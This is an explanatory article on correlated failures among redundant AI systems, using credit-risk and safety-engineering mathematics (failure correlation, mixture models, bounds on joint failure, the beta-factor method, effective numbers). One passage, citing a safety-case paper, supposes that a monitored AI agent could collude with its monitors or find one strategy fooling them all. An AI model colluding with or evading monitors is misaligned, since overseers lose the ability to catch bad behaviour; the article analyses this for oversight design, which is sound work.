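# Correlated failure, tail dependence and the effective number of independent AI systems

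## What does it mean for AI systems to fail independently?

Two systems fail independently when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Their failures are positively correlated when one failure makes the other more likely. The difference matters wherever people rely on several systems instead of one, such as a second model that checks the first model's answers, a backup service, or a panel of models that vote. Engineers call this use of several systems redundancy, or defence in depth when they combine several protections against the same accident. Much of the mathematics of correlated failure comes from credit risk, where lenders estimate how many borrowers might default in the same year.

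The case for redundancy usually starts by multiplying the systems' failure probabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this for ten AI safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together one time in ten billion, whereas a single technique that is ten times as reliable fails one time in a hundred. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which the ten techniques fail on exactly the same occasions. All ten then fail together one time in ten, and the nine extra techniques add no protection.

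### Why the multiplication needs independence

The chance that five systems all fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that the first two have, and so on. This holds whether or not the systems are independent. Independence is the further assumption that each of these factors equals p, the probability that a single system fails, regardless of the earlier failures. That assumption justifies writing the chance that n systems all fail as pⁿ. If p is 0.1, this gives one in 100,000 for five systems, but if the second factor is really 0.4 and the later ones are higher still, the chance that all five fail is far greater.

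A set of systems may not be independent as a whole even if every pair in it is. Suppose two systems each fail half the time, independently, and a third fails exactly when the first two have the same outcome (both fail or both succeed). Any two of the three are then independent. But the third always fails when the first two do, so all three fail together a quarter of the time, whereas pⁿ would give an eighth. HKUST's *Default correlation*, a set of lecture notes on loan portfolios, points out that N borrowers have N(N − 1)/2 pairwise correlations but 2ᴺ possible combinations of default and survival. Five systems therefore have 10 pairwise correlations, which are too few to determine the probabilities of all 32 combinations.

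### The population of occasions

The failure probability p is the chance that one system fails on an occasion drawn from a stated population. For a model that answers questions about drug doses, the population might be all the questions a hospital's staff send it in a year. For an online service, it might be all the minutes of that year. Each value of p has to be reported with its population, because p depends on the mix of occasions. A model that gets one routine question in a hundred wrong may get half of the unusual ones wrong.

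Joint failure means that all n systems fail on the same occasion. Its probability also depends on the population, and so does whether the systems fail independently. Two systems can fail independently within each kind of case and still have correlated failures over the mixture, as an example below will show. A claim that two models "are independent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population, just as an error rate is.

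### Two systems: ρ and c

To measure how closely two systems' failures go together, record a 1 for each system on every occasion when it fails and a 0 when it does not. The failure correlation ρ is the ordinary correlation between these two columns of zeros and ones. Statisticians also call it the phi coefficient. When both systems have the same failure probability p, each column has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two is P(both fail) − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

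ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² is the answer under independence, and the second term is what the correlation adds. Dividing the whole by p gives the conditional failure probability c, the chance that the second system fails given that the first has:

c = p + ρ(1 − p), so that P(both fail) = pc.

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, c is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. Both systems then fail on 3.7% of occasions, nearly four times the 1% expected if they failed independently.

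For a given positive correlation ρ, the rarer failures are, the more often two systems fail together relative to independent ones. If ρ = 0.1 and each system fails with probability p = 0.1, they fail together 1.9 times as often as independent systems would. At the same ρ, if p is one in a thousand, they fail together about 100 times as often. This is why HKUST warns that correlation can have a much larger effect on joint risk when default probabilities are very small. This is a problem for safety, because people add a second system precisely because they want failures to be rare. Negative correlation would help, but it can only be slight when failures are rare. At p = 0.1, ρ cannot fall below about −0.11, the value at which the two systems never fail together.

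When the two systems have different failure probabilities, a and b, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

and ρ gets harder to interpret. Take a weak system that fails one time in ten and a strong one that fails one time in a hundred, and suppose the weak one fails every time the strong one does. The weak system is then useless as a backup for the strong one. Yet ρ is only about 0.30, because the weak system also fails on many occasions when the strong one works, and those occasions hold the correlation down. The conditional failure probability now depends on the direction, too. It is 1 for the weak system given that the strong one has failed, and 0.1 the other way round.

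Work on AI uses "correlation" for several quantities, not all of which are ρ. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) scores each AI agent's answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong and correlates the scores. This gives the same number as ρ, because relabelling the two outcomes does not change a correlation. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) records classification errors as 0 or 1 but summarises them with a different coefficient, φ_K, which is designed for both categorical and numerical data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate is calculated only from cases where both have failed, so it cannot be used in the formula for double failure.

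### The latent correlation r

Another correlation, the latent correlation r, comes from a model in which each system has a hidden, continuous quantity and fails when that quantity drops below a threshold. In lending, the hidden quantity is the return on a firm's assets. *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model* (Frye, 2008) sets out the standard version, in which the hidden quantities of two firms follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r. The modeller sets each firm's threshold so that the firm defaults with the right probability, and both firms default when both quantities are below their thresholds. For an AI system, the hidden quantity might be something like its margin of competence on a given case, which nobody observes directly.

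When r is positive, ρ for the same pair of systems is smaller, because recording each outcome as a 0 or a 1 discards most of the information in the hidden quantity. Two systems can both come close to the failure threshold, but if only one crosses it, they are recorded as a failure and a success. At p = 0.1, a failure correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.57. The gap also depends on p. If r stays at 0.57 while each system's failure probability drops to 0.01, ρ falls to about 0.16. Using a latent correlation in the two-system formula therefore overstates the chance that both systems fail, and using ρ as the correlation of the normal variables understates it.

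### Why failures coincide

A common factor is a shared condition that changes every system's failure probability at once. Suppose several systems read documents from one scanner, and the scanner damages one document in ten. Each system fails on 5% of clean documents and 55% of damaged ones, so p is 0.1 overall. Suppose also that the systems fail independently of one another given the state of the document. Two of these systems still fail together on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of documents, which makes ρ equal to 0.25. If the first system fails, the document is probably damaged, so the second system is more likely to fail too. Five such systems all fail on about one document in 200, compared with one in 100,000 if their failures were independent.

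HKUST derives that, in this kind of model, the correlation ρ equals the variance of the shifting failure probability divided by p(1 − p). If the shared condition never changes the failure probability, the variance and the correlation are both zero.

Such examples illustrate what philosophers call the common cause principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* states it, if two events occur together more often than chance would give, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent once that cause is held fixed. The entry also cautions that a variable can satisfy the principle's statistical conditions without being a common cause. A variable that accounts for correlated failures in test data therefore may not have caused them.

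A shared supplier is a simple example of a common cause of failure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported problems at Claude as well. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to its own bot-management module, which is not part of ChatGPT or Claude.

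One failure can also cause another. Credit researchers call this contagion. A firm that defaults may bring down others that would otherwise have survived. Among AI systems, one model might pass a wrong result to a second model that relies on it, or users might leave a failed service and overload its competitor.

AI systems can also fail together because they deliberately coordinate. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might argue that an advanced AI system is safe, considers an AI agent monitored by several other models. The agent and its monitors might coordinate to let bad behaviour through. The agent might also find one strategy that fools every monitor without their cooperation, because they share a weakness.

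All of these mechanisms can produce the same ρ. If two systems each fail on 10% of occasions and both fail on 3.7%, the correlation is 0.3 whether the cause is a scanner, a chain of errors or a secret agreement. But the remedies have little in common. Adding a second scanner can help when the first is bad, but it does not stop agents from communicating, which calls for a different measure, such as a ban on communication.

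An overlap in time cannot establish whether outages had a common cause. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* quotes OpenAI's explanation of its own outage, "a routing error". Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" and, as CircleID notes, named no outside provider. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had triggered the ChatGPT outage, though users moving from one service to another may have overloaded it. The company statements did not settle whether these outages had a common cause.

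### All fail, or at least one fails

Whether correlation is harmful depends on how the systems are combined. For two systems, this follows from the formulas above, because the chance that at least one fails is 2p − P(both fail). Any increase in P(both fail) therefore lowers the chance of at least one failure by the same amount. At p = 0.1, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.3 raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 3.7% and lowers the chance that at least one fails from 19% to 16.3%.

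The contrast is greater with ten systems. If each fails one time in ten and they fail independently, at least one fails on 65% of occasions. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together on 10% of occasions and all work on the other 90%. Correlation therefore helps a chain of ten AI agents in which every step must succeed, because it concentrates the failures on fewer occasions. It harms a set of ten backups, any one of which is enough, because they are more likely to all fail at once.

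Redundant systems can serve as backups for one another, or they can vote. A vote gives a wrong result when more than half of the systems fail, which is called majority failure. If each of five systems fails with probability p = 0.1, majority failure occurs about 0.9% of the time when they are independent and 10% of the time when they are perfectly correlated. A vote can therefore lose most of its value to correlation, as backups can, although even with independent systems majority failure is much more likely than the one in 100,000 chance that all five fail.

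### Why the question arises for AI

AI systems developed separately can still fail together if they share data, input variables or an underlying model. Li and colleagues, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, describe hospitals that each develop a model to predict medicine doses from similar public datasets. Several of these models could prescribe wrong doses at the same time, even though the hospitals may believe that their tools are separate. Li and colleagues also consider models with overlapping input variables, and models that different organisations adapt from one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products are built. A defect in the foundation model is likely to carry over into every adapted version.

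Buying AI systems from different companies protects against shared failures only to the extent that their models make different errors. Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models and found that models with the same developer or architecture tend to make more similar errors, but that accurate models tend to make similar errors even when they share neither. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) relays the view of Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that an insurer may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price losses that hit many clients at once when an AI provider fails.

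Organisations also use these related models to check one another. In software, one model may write the code, another defend it and a third attack it to find flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when all three come from the same kind of generative model, their failures correlate and some defects become hard for any stage to catch. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that models with the same blind spot would agree with high confidence and no warning, so a human reviewer could not tell from their verdicts alone whether the work was sound or the models had all missed the same flaw. Reviewers will usually take the agreement as evidence that the work is sound.

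## How far does the chance of joint failure fall as correlated systems are added?

If independent systems each fail one time in ten, each added system divides the chance of joint failure by ten. Correlated systems have no such rule, because the failure probability p and the failure correlation ρ determine how often two systems fail together, but not how often three or more do. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, ten similar systems might all fail together 3.2% of the time or only one time in 77,000, even if shared conditions are the only link between them. The chance of joint failure depends mostly on how often conditions make every system certain, or nearly certain, to fail.

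### A failure probability that changes with conditions

Suppose that n similar systems face the same conditions on each occasion, and let Q be the probability that any one of them fails under those conditions. Q is a random quantity, because conditions vary from one occasion to the next, and its average over the whole population of occasions is p. Suppose also that the systems fail independently of one another once the conditions are fixed. If Q is 0.5 on some occasion, three systems all fail with probability 0.5³, and n systems all fail with probability Qⁿ. Averaging over all conditions gives

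P(all n fail) = E[Qⁿ],

where E stands for the average. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, call this an exchangeable Bernoulli mixture model. "Bernoulli" refers to outcomes that are either 0 or 1, and "exchangeable" means that swapping the systems' labels changes none of the probabilities.

In the earlier scanner example, Q is 0.05 for clean documents and 0.55 for the one in ten that the scanner damages. Ten systems then all fail on about 0.1 × 0.55¹⁰, or 0.025%, of documents. Clean documents on which all ten fail make up less than one in a trillion of all documents, even though nine tenths of documents are clean. Because Q is raised to the power of the number of systems, almost all joint failures of many systems occur under the worst conditions, so a model of joint failure has to represent those conditions accurately.

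The chance that two systems both fail is E[Q²], which equals pc, where c = p + ρ(1 − p) is the probability that one system fails given that the other has. Knowing p and ρ is therefore the same as knowing the average and variance of Q. The chance that three systems all fail is E[Q³], which can differ between distributions with the same average and variance. In these models, the chance that all n systems fail is never less than pⁿ. Frey and McNeil point out that ρ also cannot be negative, because it is proportional to the variance of Q.

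### Three models with the same p and ρ

In a common-shock model, one event makes every system fail at once. An outage at a provider that all the systems depend on would be an example. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies the model to questions, some of which are so hard that every language model gets them wrong. Let w be the probability of the shock, and let each system fail independently with probability a on all other occasions. Q is then either 1 or a. To match a given p and ρ, the two unknowns must satisfy

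w + (1 − w)a = p and w + (1 − w)a² = p² + ρp(1 − p),

which gives a = p(1 − ρ) and w = pρ/(1 − p + pρ). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, a is 0.07 and w is 0.03/0.93, or about 0.032. The chance that all n systems fail is w + (1 − w)aⁿ.

The beta-binomial model allows Q to take any value between 0 and 1. It gives Q a beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval with two adjustable parameters, and p and ρ determine both. In the example the parameters are about 0.23 and 2.1. Most occasions then have a Q close to zero, and a thin tail of bad occasions stretches towards 1. The chance of joint failure is easiest to calculate one system at a time. If the first k systems have all failed, the next one fails with probability

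(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ).

The chance that a system fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed, is 0.1 for the first system, 0.37 for the second, and then 0.52, 0.61 and 0.67. The chance that all five fail is the product of these numbers, about 0.008. The chance rises with each system because each failure is further evidence that conditions are bad.

The one-factor Gaussian model is the hidden-variable model of lending, extended to any number of systems. Each system's hidden quantity is

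X = √r Z + √(1 − r) ε,

where Z is a normal variable that all the systems share, ε is a normal variable of the system's own, and r is the latent correlation. The failure threshold t is −1.28 if p is 0.1. Once Z is known, only ε remains uncertain, so

Q = Φ((t − √r Z) / √(1 − r)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With r at 0.57, to match ρ = 0.3, Q is 2.5% when Z is at its average of 0, 21% when Z is −1, 64% when Z is −2 and 93% when Z is −3. It comes ever closer to 1 as Z falls, but never reaches it.

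Credit analysts have used both of these smoother models. Frey and McNeil show that the beta version is close to a one-factor form of Credit Suisse's CreditRisk+, and that the Gaussian version corresponds to two other industry standards, CreditMetrics and the KMV model.

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the chance that all n systems fail is:

| Number of systems (n) | Independent | Beta-binomial | One-factor Gaussian | Common shock |
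|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0191 | 0.0199 | 0.0326 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0077 | 0.0090 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0021 | 0.0031 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00052 | 0.0011 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.000019 | 0.00012 | 0.032 |

The three correlated models give exactly the same chance of joint failure for two systems, because they share p and ρ. For three systems, the common-shock figure is well above the other two, and for ten systems it is about ten times the Gaussian figure. No amount of test data on pairs of systems could distinguish these models.

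The models also differ widely in how many systems it takes to bring the chance of joint failure down to one in a thousand. Three are enough if the systems are independent, compared with 15 in the beta-binomial model and 22 in the Gaussian model. In the common-shock model, no number is enough.

### Why some models keep improving and others stop

With independent systems, Q is the same on every occasion. Each added system multiplies the chance of joint failure by p, so the chance falls exponentially. The fall can still be exponential when systems are correlated. In the scanner example, Q is at most 0.55, so each added system eventually multiplies the chance of joint failure by about 0.55. The chance falls much more slowly than it would with a factor of 0.1, but twenty such systems would still all fail together on fewer than one document in a million.

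In the beta-binomial and Gaussian models, Q has no such ceiling below 1, and there are always worse, rarer conditions in which it is closer to 1. When n is large, all n systems are likely to fail together only if Q is within roughly 1/n of 1. At Q = 0.9, for instance, ten systems all fail about 35% of the time, but a hundred do so only about three times in 100,000. As systems are added, joint failure therefore depends on increasingly rare conditions, and its chance falls at the same rate as the chance of those conditions.

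In the beta-binomial model, the chance that Q is within a small distance u of 1 is proportional to u raised to the power (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. This power is 2.1 in the example, so for large n the chance of joint failure falls as n⁻²·¹, and doubling the number of systems divides it by about four. If the systems were independent, going from ten to twenty would divide it by ten billion. In the Gaussian model the chance falls more slowly, roughly as n⁻¹·⁴ between ten and a hundred systems, and more slowly still after that. The power eventually approaches (1 − r)/r, or about 0.75, but only at very large n.

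In the common-shock model, the chance that every system fails cannot fall below 3.2%, because Q equals 1 on 3.2% of occasions. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first two added systems. A second system cuts the chance of complete failure from 10% to 3.7%, a third cuts it to 3.26%, and a fourth removes less than a hundredth of the remaining chance. Further systems help only on occasions without a shock, when three systems already rarely all fail.

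The same reasoning gives a general rule for this class of models. As n grows, Qⁿ shrinks to zero for every Q below 1 and stays at 1 when Q is exactly 1. The chance of joint failure therefore falls towards the probability that Q equals 1. There is a positive floor only if some condition makes every system fail for certain, and the floor is the probability of that condition. (The average error of a group and the error of its majority vote have floors of a different kind, which do not require certain failure.)

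For a practical number of systems, near-certain failure is almost as bad as certain failure. If Q is 0.99 under some condition, ten systems all fail together 90% of the time under that condition. The difference matters only with hundreds of systems. A test probably could not distinguish a condition that defeats every system from one that defeats each system 99 times in 100, unless it reproduced that condition many times.

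Frey and McNeil compare the beta and Gaussian models with two others that have the same p and ρ, and find that the distributions of Q diverge only after the 99th percentile. They conclude that the exact form of the model matters little to a lender once p and ρ are fixed, although those two numbers are difficult to estimate. In the example above, the 99th percentile of Q is also similar in the two models, at about 0.73 in the beta model and 0.77 in the Gaussian model.

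That conclusion is useful to a bank estimating how many of its loans might default in a bad year, but less useful for a set of backups that fails only if every one of them does. Conditions with Q above 0.9 occur on about 0.12% of occasions in the beta model and 0.25% in the Gaussian model. These conditions lie beyond the 99th percentile, and the difference in how often they occur is why the two models give different answers for twenty systems. Frey and McNeil's comparison also includes only smooth distributions. A common-shock model with the same p and ρ has a Q of 1 at the 99th percentile, so it would have stood out well before their four curves separate.

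One of the four models is based on the Clayton copula. A copula is a formula that describes how variables depend on one another, apart from each variable's own distribution. For this model, Frey and McNeil give the chance that n systems all fail as (np^(−θ) − n + 1)^(−1/θ), where θ sets the strength of the dependence. With θ chosen so that ρ = 0.3, the chance is about 0.0083 for five systems and 0.0025 for ten, between the beta-binomial and Gaussian figures. It also falls toward zero as a power of n.

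### The lowest and highest values that p and ρ allow

p and ρ restrict the chance of joint failure but do not determine it. For systems linked only by a shared Q, the upper and lower limits on that chance both have short formulas.

The lower limit comes from looking only at the occasions on which one particular system fails. Those occasions over-represent bad conditions, in proportion to Q, so the average of Q among them is E[Q²]/p, which equals c. The other n − 1 systems all fail with probability Qⁿ⁻¹, and the average of a power is at least the power of the average. They therefore all fail on at least cⁿ⁻¹ of those occasions, and

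P(all n fail) ≥ p·cⁿ⁻¹.

The chance equals this limit when Q is either 0 or c. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, no system fails on 73% of occasions, and on the other 27% each system independently has a 37% chance of failing. Ten systems then all fail with probability 0.000013. This is the most favourable case, but the probability is still about 130,000 times the 10⁻¹⁰ expected under independence, and it takes six systems to bring the chance of joint failure below one in a thousand.

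The common-shock model gives the upper limit. To prove this, draw the curve qⁿ for q between 0 and 1, with n at least 3. Then draw the parabola that touches the curve at a = p(1 − ρ) and meets it again at q = 1. The curve minus the parabola equals (q − a)²(q − 1) multiplied by a polynomial with no negative coefficients. Since q − 1 is never positive on this interval, the parabola is never below the curve. The average of qⁿ over the distribution of Q is therefore at most the average of the parabola. That second average depends only on E[Q] and E[Q²], so it is the same for every model with the given p and ρ. In the common-shock model Q is always a or 1, exactly where the curve and the parabola meet, so the two averages are equal. It follows that

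P(all n fail) ≤ w + (1 − w)[p(1 − ρ)]ⁿ, with w = pρ/(1 − p + pρ).

For ten systems in the example, the upper limit is 0.032, about 2,500 times the lower limit. The two limits are equal at n = 2, and the gap between them widens with each system added.

As n grows, the upper limit approaches w, so w is the highest floor compatible with p and ρ. When failures are rare, w is close to pρ. If each system fails once in a thousand occasions and ρ is 0.1, then a condition that is certain to defeat every system can arise on at most about one occasion in 10,000. To guarantee a floor below one in a million using only these two numbers, a developer would need a ρ of about 0.001. Confirming such a small correlation would require a very large number of failures. A moderate ρ does not prove that a floor exists, because the most favourable model has the same ρ and no floor.

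These formulas assume similar systems. If the systems differ, system i has its own failure probability Qᵢ under given conditions, and the chance that all n fail is E[Q₁Q₂…Qₙ]. This is at least the product of their overall failure probabilities, as long as the same change in conditions makes every system more likely to fail. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (Ansari and Lütkebohmert, 2024) derives bounds for loan portfolios of this kind, in which borrowers default independently once a common risk factor is known and become more likely to default as it rises.

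### Pairwise correlation does not fix joint failure

The three models in the table prove that p and ρ do not determine the chance that three systems all fail. A more general proof needs no assumption about shared conditions. Three systems have eight possible combinations of failure and success. Suppose all eight have positive probabilities. Add a small amount ε to the probability of each of the four combinations with an odd number of failures, and subtract ε from each of the four with an even number.

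Each system's failure probability stays the same, because the system fails in two of the combinations that gain ε and two that lose it. The chance that any given pair both fail also stays the same, because the case where the third system works loses ε and the case where it fails gains ε. But the chance that all three fail rises by ε. Two sets of systems can therefore have the same failure probabilities and pairwise correlations but different chances that all their systems fail together.

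The same argument works for any larger number of systems, with the signs alternating by the number of systems that work. So even knowing exactly how often every group of nine systems fails together would not determine how often all ten do. Anyone who wants to know how often all the models in a pool are wrong therefore has to count those cases directly. Chen states the pairwise result for language models and describes it as a special case of a classical fact about joint distributions. Chen also counted the joint failures of 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, all of them were wrong more often than a Gaussian model fitted to the pairs predicts.

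Chen also describes the common-shock and Gaussian models as the two extremes of what the pairwise data allow. This is right about the floor, since the common-shock model has the highest possible floor and the Gaussian model has none. But for a finite number of systems, the Gaussian model is far from the lower extreme. In the example, its figure for ten systems is about 240 times the lowest value that a shared Q allows, and the beta-binomial model also gives a lower figure than the Gaussian.

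If shared conditions are not the only link between the systems, the range is wider still. Take three systems with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, which means each pair fails together on 3.7% of occasions. Suppose the third system never fails on those occasions, and each system fails alone on another 2.6%. Each system then fails on 10% of occasions, as required, but all three never fail at once. At the other extreme, every double failure could be a triple failure, so that all three fail on 3.7% of occasions. This is the maximum, because all three cannot fail together more often than two of them do.

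Ten systems with the same p and ρ could behave similarly. Suppose that five systems chosen at random fail together on 16.65% of occasions, one chosen at random fails alone on 16.75%, and none fails on the rest. Each system then fails on 10% of occasions and each pair fails together on 3.7%, but no more than five ever fail at once. Something close to this could happen if an operator installed faulty updates on five servers at a time and always left the other five alone. Updating in batches would make failures positively correlated while preventing all ten servers from failing at once.

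Pairwise data show that many systems sometimes fail together, but they cannot show that all do. When one of the ten systems fails, an average of 9 × 0.37 = 3.33 of the other nine also fail. Since this average is above three, at least four of the others must sometimes fail too, so the batches of five are as small as this correlation permits.

Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, describe every exchangeable distribution with a given p and ρ, including those that no shared Q can produce. They prove that each one is a mixture of extreme distributions in which the number of failures takes at most three values. The ten-system example is one of these extreme distributions, with zero, one or five failures.

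They then calculate the effect of this freedom on a portfolio of 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of default in a year. With a correlation of 1/6, the number of defaults that would be exceeded in no more than one year in a hundred can be anything from 2 to 55, and the beta mixture model gives 29. If the correlation were unknown, the range would be 1 to 100, so knowing it helps, but the highest possible number is still more than 25 times the lowest. With a correlation of 1/2 the range is 1 to 93, so a stronger correlation does not necessarily make the number of defaults easier to predict.

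Frey and McNeil's finding that the choice of model hardly matters up to the 99th percentile is consistent with this, because they compared four plausible smooth models, while Fontana and colleagues considered every distribution that fits the two numbers. Many of those distributions would be unrealistic for actual borrowers because they allow the number of defaults to take only two or three values. The wide range still helps separate what the data imply from what the choice of model adds.

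Bruno de Finetti proved that if exchangeable systems belong to an unlimited supply of similar ones, a shared random Q always describes their failures. The narrower limits, from p·cⁿ⁻¹ up to the common-shock value, then apply. Assuming an unlimited supply is reasonable for models drawn from a large and varied market, but not for a fixed set of ten servers on a rotating schedule.

### The beta-factor method

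Safety engineers dealt with correlated failures long before anyone compared language models, and they usually use a form of the common-shock model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first official guidance on modelling common-cause failures to the Reactor Safety Study, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975. K. N. Fleming proposed what engineers now call the beta-factor model the same year. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied common-cause failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and reported general difficulty in assessing their effect on redundant safety systems.

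The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. (It has nothing to do with the beta distribution.) Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain that the method splits a component's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β) times the total, and a common-cause part, β times the total. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. If each component fails on demand with probability p, and p is small, the chance that all n fail is approximately

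βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

This is the common-shock formula with w close to βp and a equal to (1 − β)p. When failures are rare, β therefore nearly equals both the failure correlation ρ and c.

Suppose that a valve fails to close one time in a hundred, and that β is 10%. Two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow, both fail about 0.108% of the time, against 0.01% if they were independent. A third valve cuts this by 7%, to about 0.100%, and a fourth cuts the remaining risk by less than a tenth of one percent. Common causes contribute 0.1% however many valves there are, which is already almost all of the risk with two valves. Halving β would therefore help more than adding any number of valves, because it would nearly halve the chance of joint failure.

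β therefore often matters more than the number of components. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, design diversity and staff training. According to Hauge and colleagues, the answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the devices that process signals and determine whether to act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. An earlier method, which Humphreys published in 1987, allowed values from 0.01% to 30%.

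Hauge and colleagues compared such assumptions with oil and gas industry records. They searched some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations for dangerous failures that went unnoticed until a test or a real demand. Components failed from shared causes more often than reliability calculations usually assumed. The team proposed a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5%, 7% and 5% in a 2013 industry handbook. If two shutdown valves each fail one time in a hundred, raising β from 5% to 12% more than doubles the chance that both fail, from about 0.06% to 0.13%.

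These figures are averages over installations that differed widely. Some had no common-cause failures for certain types of component, and others had an excessive share. The figures also depend on how the analyst counts common-cause failures. Among 346 level transmitters, Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures, of which 13 belonged to three common-cause events that affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Another estimator, also from US nuclear guidance of 1988, counts every common-cause event as a double failure and gives 6/47, or 13%. Hauge and colleagues consider the higher estimate rather cautious, because transmitters that failed from the same cause did not necessarily protect the same equipment. They note that the lower estimate may be too low, because it counts the nine failures in the largest event as two.

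The event with nine failures also shows a weakness of the beta-factor model, which allows a component to fail only alone or with its whole group. In a group of four components, the model rules out a common cause that disables two or three, although engineers observe such events. An extension called the PDS method, developed in the Norwegian petroleum industry, redefines β as the chance that a second specified component fails from the same cause, given that the first has failed. This is close to the conditional failure probability c. The method applies correction factors that depend on the number of components and how many must work, so that a common cause can disable part of a group.

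The all-or-nothing assumption is pessimistic if β comes from accurate data on pairs, because the common-shock model gives the highest chance of joint failure that a shared Q allows. It is sensible for a safety calculation to err in that direction. But if β comes from a checklist, the calculation can easily underestimate the chance of joint failure, as the petroleum data suggest. The result is nearly proportional to β, so a pessimistic formula cannot make up for a β that is less than half its true value.

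To reduce β, engineers must find out why components fail together. Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. If sand in a pipe makes two valves fail, the sand is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the valves are similar and sit in the same stretch of pipe. A filter removes the sand, and using different types of valve might weaken the coupling. For AI models, the coupling factor might be a shared provider, training set or document scanner.

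Hauge and colleagues warn that using different designs may lead to more maintenance mistakes, because technicians have less practice with each type of device. The benefit also varies with the equipment. A liquid-level gauge can give wrong readings when the density of the liquid changes, so a second gauge that works on another physical principle is valuable. Valves and pressure sensors behave more consistently as operating conditions change, so the team expects less benefit from mixing their designs.

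## How many independent systems is a correlated set worth?

People often summarise a correlated set by its effective number, which is the number of independent systems that would match it on some stated measure. This number depends heavily on the measure. Ten systems with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3 count as 2.7 independent systems when the measure is how much the share of failing systems varies between occasions. When the measure is the chance that all ten fail, they count as anything from 1.5 to 4.9, depending on how shared conditions affect them. In a majority vote, even an unlimited supply of such systems can do worse than three independent ones.

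### The share of systems that fail

The best-known effective number comes from survey statistics. Pollsters save money by interviewing people in clusters, such as ten residents of one village. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so these ten interviews provide less information about a country than ten scattered ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Kish divided the actual variance of an estimate by the variance that a simple random sample would give, and called the ratio the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 widens a confidence interval by about 22%.

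The same calculation works for AI systems. Suppose that n systems each fail with probability p and that every pair has failure correlation ρ. On each occasion, record the share of the systems that fail. This share averages p, whatever n and ρ are. Its variance is the sum of n variances, each p(1 − p), and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p), divided by n²:

Var(share) = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

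For m independent systems the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives Kish's effective number:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this derivation for several lines of reasoning that vote on an answer, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it for agents that debate before they vote. The match is exact when every system has the same p and every pair has the same ρ. If only the correlations differ, the match is still exact with the average pairwise correlation in place of ρ. If the failure probabilities also differ, the match is approximate.

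The variance also splits into two parts:

Var(share) = ρp(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n.

Adding systems shrinks the second part but not the first, so the variance can never fall below ρp(1 − p). This floor is the variance of Q, the failure probability under the conditions of the day. In a very large set, the share that fails on any occasion is close to Q, which still varies with the conditions however many systems are added.

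If each system fails with probability p = 0.1 and the correlation between any two failures is ρ = 0.3, the share of ten systems that fail has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, compared with 9.5 if they were independent. Adding more systems cannot reduce it below about 16. Kish's effective number is 2.7 for ten systems, 3.0 for twenty and 3.26 for a hundred. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here and would be 2 if ρ were 0.5.

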